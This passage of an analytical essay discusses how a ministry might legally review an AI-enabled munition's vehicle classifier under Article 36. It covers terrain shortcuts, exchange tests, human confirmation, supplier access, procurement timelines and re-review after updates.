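The reviewer could send the munition back for retraining. The developer would add photographs of civilian vehicles on dirt and military vehicles on paving, so that the ground no longer predicts the label. The ministry should then make 400 new images, because the developer may have trained on the old ones. Suppose the retrained classifier mislabels eight of them. The measured error rate is 2 percent, but the confidence interval runs from roughly 1 to 4 percent, so the reviewer still cannot be confident that the true rate is below the limit. The 3,000 error-free trials were of the old version, so the developer has to repeat them. Since retraining can hide a shortcut without removing it, the engineers should include riverbeds and building sites this time.

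Restricting the munition to tested terrain is quicker. It also fits Article 36, since only some uses appear to be unlawful. The developer could load a map of paved roads and program the munition not to strike anywhere else. But the trials covered only paved roads near the training ground, so the restriction should also specify the region, season and light. Otherwise it could allow strikes on a snow-covered highway, where nobody has tested the munition. The restriction may also rule out many of the places where the army wants to use it.

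The ministry could also require human confirmation, so that the munition strikes only after an operator approves, instead of whenever nobody cancels, and does nothing if the data link fails. It would then have to test the operators on vehicles that the classifier gets wrong, because images that mislead the model may also be difficult for people. Suppose operators see the 60 mislabelled vehicles on video, mixed with real military vehicles, with the word "military" on the screen and 12 seconds to decide. If they approve strikes on nine of the 60, the combined error rate is 9 in 400, or about 2.3 percent. This is much lower than 15 percent but still slightly above the limit, and tired operators might do worse.

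Refusing approval is the right decision if none of these conditions would work in practice. If the army wants the munition for villages with dirt tracks and expects the enemy to jam the data link, neither the map nor the operator would make it usable there. A refusal would apply only to this version for this use, and the developer could submit another version.

Given these figures, the best choice seems to be restricting the munition to paved roads in the tested region and reconsidering after retraining. Human confirmation alone is weaker because it relies on a working data link and an attentive operator every time. Officials could still decide not to buy a munition with such a narrow use. Goussac and Liivoja explain in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2025 Series* (2025) that a finding of unlawfulness should overrule any advice in favour of using a weapon, but a finding of lawfulness leaves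 decision-makers free to consider other advice, whether technical, strategic or of another kind.

### When the attributions look clean

Suppose the Shapley values had attributed only 4 percent of the rise to the background, and every heat map had neatly outlined the vehicle. The reviewer orders the exchange test anyway, and the classifier still mislabels 60 of the 400 civilian vehicles.

The test result should decide the matter because it shows what the classifier did when the ground changed, and the control with other paved roads has already ruled out editing as the main cause. The condition of use stays the same. Under "check on the explanation", the reviewer should write that the exchange test contradicted the attributions, and should stop relying on that attribution method for other claims about this classifier.

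The clean attributions were never strong evidence. In the planted-shortcut trials, the method missed the shortcut in 4 of 20 flawed classifiers (20 percent) and correctly found nothing in 14 of 20 clean ones (70 percent). If the reviewer initially thought that the classifier was as likely as not to rely on the background, the chance that it does so despite a clean result is:

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 22%

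The true figure could well be higher, since real shortcuts may be subtler than planted ones. A 22 percent chance of a serious defect is too high for a reviewer to skip a test that needs only 400 images.

The engineers should still find out why the attributions were wrong. They may have computed them only for photographs taken on paved roads, where there was no dirt to highlight. Or the classifier may respond to the contrast between a vehicle and the ground, and the attributions could then fall on the vehicle's outline. To test this, the engineers darken the dirt in the 400 images to match asphalt but leave the ruts and stones. If the errors drop from 60 to 12, the brightness of the ground matters more than its texture. Pale concrete and harvested fields might then cause the same errors, and a rule that only banned dirt tracks would be too narrow.

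Conversely, the attributions might assign 35 percent to the background while the classifier mislabels only two of the 400 vehicles. The explanation may be false, or the background may affect the score but rarely change the label. Either way, the claim still holds for dirt tracks like those in the images, and the heat map is no reason for the reviewer to prohibit using the munition there.

### Access to the model and dependence on its makers

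The exchange test needs only labels from a sealed copy of the classifier, while explanation methods may need scores or weights. The ministry should also ask for the training data, because without it the ministry cannot know which conditions are new to the classifier or whether some test images nearly duplicate training photographs. If a supplier refuses access to any of these, the reviewer should record the refusal under "remaining doubt" and consider a stricter condition of use, so that secrecy makes the weapon less useful to the buyer and harder to sell.

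Access is easier to settle before the contract is signed. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Goussac and Boulanin (2026) point out that the contract determines what a supplier must deliver and prove. They want states to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and testing protocols. For the munition, the contract could require an error rate below 2 percent in an exchange test that uses images the supplier has never seen.

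Governments are also in a hurry. Goussac and Boulanin report that representatives of the defence technology companies Palantir and Anduril told a UK parliamentary committee that AI firms measure product timelines in weeks or months, whereas traditional procurement can take decades. According to Goussac and Boulanin, procurement agencies must choose between waiting until a system meets established safety standards and looking for new measures that suit AI. An exchange test would probably fit a short schedule much better than trying to understand the whole network, since engineers could edit and run 400 images within days or weeks.

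Security classification limits who can find mistakes in the file. The training photographs may reveal what a surveillance aircraft can see, so the academic researchers best able to criticise a heat map may not have clearance to look at it. The ministry could ask a team of cleared engineers who took no part in the original analysis to repeat at least one test from the raw images.

The lawyer who signs the review usually cannot repeat any of the technical work, and the experts who did it may work for the manufacturer. Battlefield commanders can also carry out legal reviews, but Buchan doubts that they would have the technical knowledge, or access to the right experts, to review a complex AI system. Goussac and Boulanin conclude that procurement authorities must keep the ability to test suppliers' claims independently, though they also list a shortage of skilled workers among militaries' difficulties.

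Another reason to rely mainly on tests is that a lawyer may be unable to judge whether an engineer chose a sensible baseline for a Shapley calculation, but can ask who picked the 400 images, how many errors there were and what happened in the control. The file should name the person responsible for each entry. If the same employee of the developer produced both the explanation and the check on it, the reviewer should treat the explanation as unchecked.

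The later entries also have to reach the people who use the weapon. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) makes a named official accountable for an AI system at each stage of its life. That official must document and accept the system's risks, limitations and controls, and communicate them before another official takes over. The engineers can keep the heat maps, but the remaining doubts and conditions of use should be passed on when the munition enters service.

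The same policy requires AI technologies to be "explainable", which includes being able to trace the relationship between their inputs and outputs. The exchange test would help meet this requirement because it documents how changing the input affects the output.

### Explanations that expire

Each test score and attribution in the file applies to only one version of the classifier, so an update makes both kinds of result equally out of date.

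Lawyers disagree about when a modified weapon needs another review. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano suggest borrowing a standard from the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of the law on cyber operations. Under that standard, "significant changes" require a new review, but "minor changes" that do not affect a tool's operational effects do not. They admit that the line is hard to draw in practice. Buchan, who uses a similar test of material change, would not require a new review if engineers made a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel, but would require one if a state modified software that defended its own networks so that the software could pursue attackers into theirs.

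An Australian Department of Defence rule likewise requires a legal review of "materially modified" weapons before they enter service. Australia plans to go further by reviewing autonomous weapons throughout their service life. Copeland divides such a review into three stages. Lawyers first inform the designers of the state's obligations, then determine whether the weapon is lawful, and finally monitor it in service.

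The size of a change to a neural network is a poor guide to its legal importance. Suppose an update raises the classifier's accuracy on 1,000 test images from 97 to 98 percent by correcting 20 old errors and introducing 10 new ones. If all 10 new errors are ambulances that the old version labelled correctly, the change is clearly material. The ministry can find this out by running the same tests on both versions and comparing every label. It should also add new images each time, in case the developer has started training the classifier to pass the existing tests.

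Some suppliers may provide AI as a service and update it continuously. Goussac and Boulanin observe that this conflicts with the traditional assumption that a military buys a finished product that meets fixed requirements. The contract for the munition could prohibit any update until the ministry has tested it, but this would be harder to enforce if field units modify their own weapons. In April 2026, the ICRC brought lawyers, soldiers and engineers together in Kyiv to discuss legal reviews of weapons that many different groups develop and modify, according to *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* (2026), a notice from Harvard Law School's PILAC programme.

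A weapon that learns during operations is harder to review, because it can change without anyone deciding to update it. Many legal scholars favour periodic reviews after deployment. But Article 36 reviews are supposed to prevent unlawful use, and reviewers may discover a new behaviour a month later, after the weapon has attacked the wrong vehicles. Each review would therefore have to cover the weapon's present behaviour and everything it could plausibly learn before the next one.

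That is realistic only if the developer limits what the weapon can learn. The developer might let it improve its aim at moving vehicles, for example, but not change which vehicles count as targets or how close to civilians it will strike. Explanations also become less useful, because each munition could learn something different and need its own heat maps. For this munition, the simplest condition is that the classifier does not learn after approval. The developer could still collect images during flights, train a new version on them and submit it for review.

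### Published practice

No published legal review appears to have relied on saliency maps, concept tests or analysis of a network's internals. Most reviews are secret, so some states may have used these methods. But including them in the munition's file remains a proposal, with no public example to show how reviewers, developers or courts would respond.

States have begun to share more about their procedures. At a meeting in Geneva in March 2025, government experts presented how their countries review autonomous and AI-enabled weapons, and *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises the presentations. According to Copeland's March 2024 article, the Australian Defence Force planned to trial its functional review for 12 to 24 months. Australia could publish a worked example about an invented weapon, with a complete file and realistic test results, without revealing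 where any real weapon fails.
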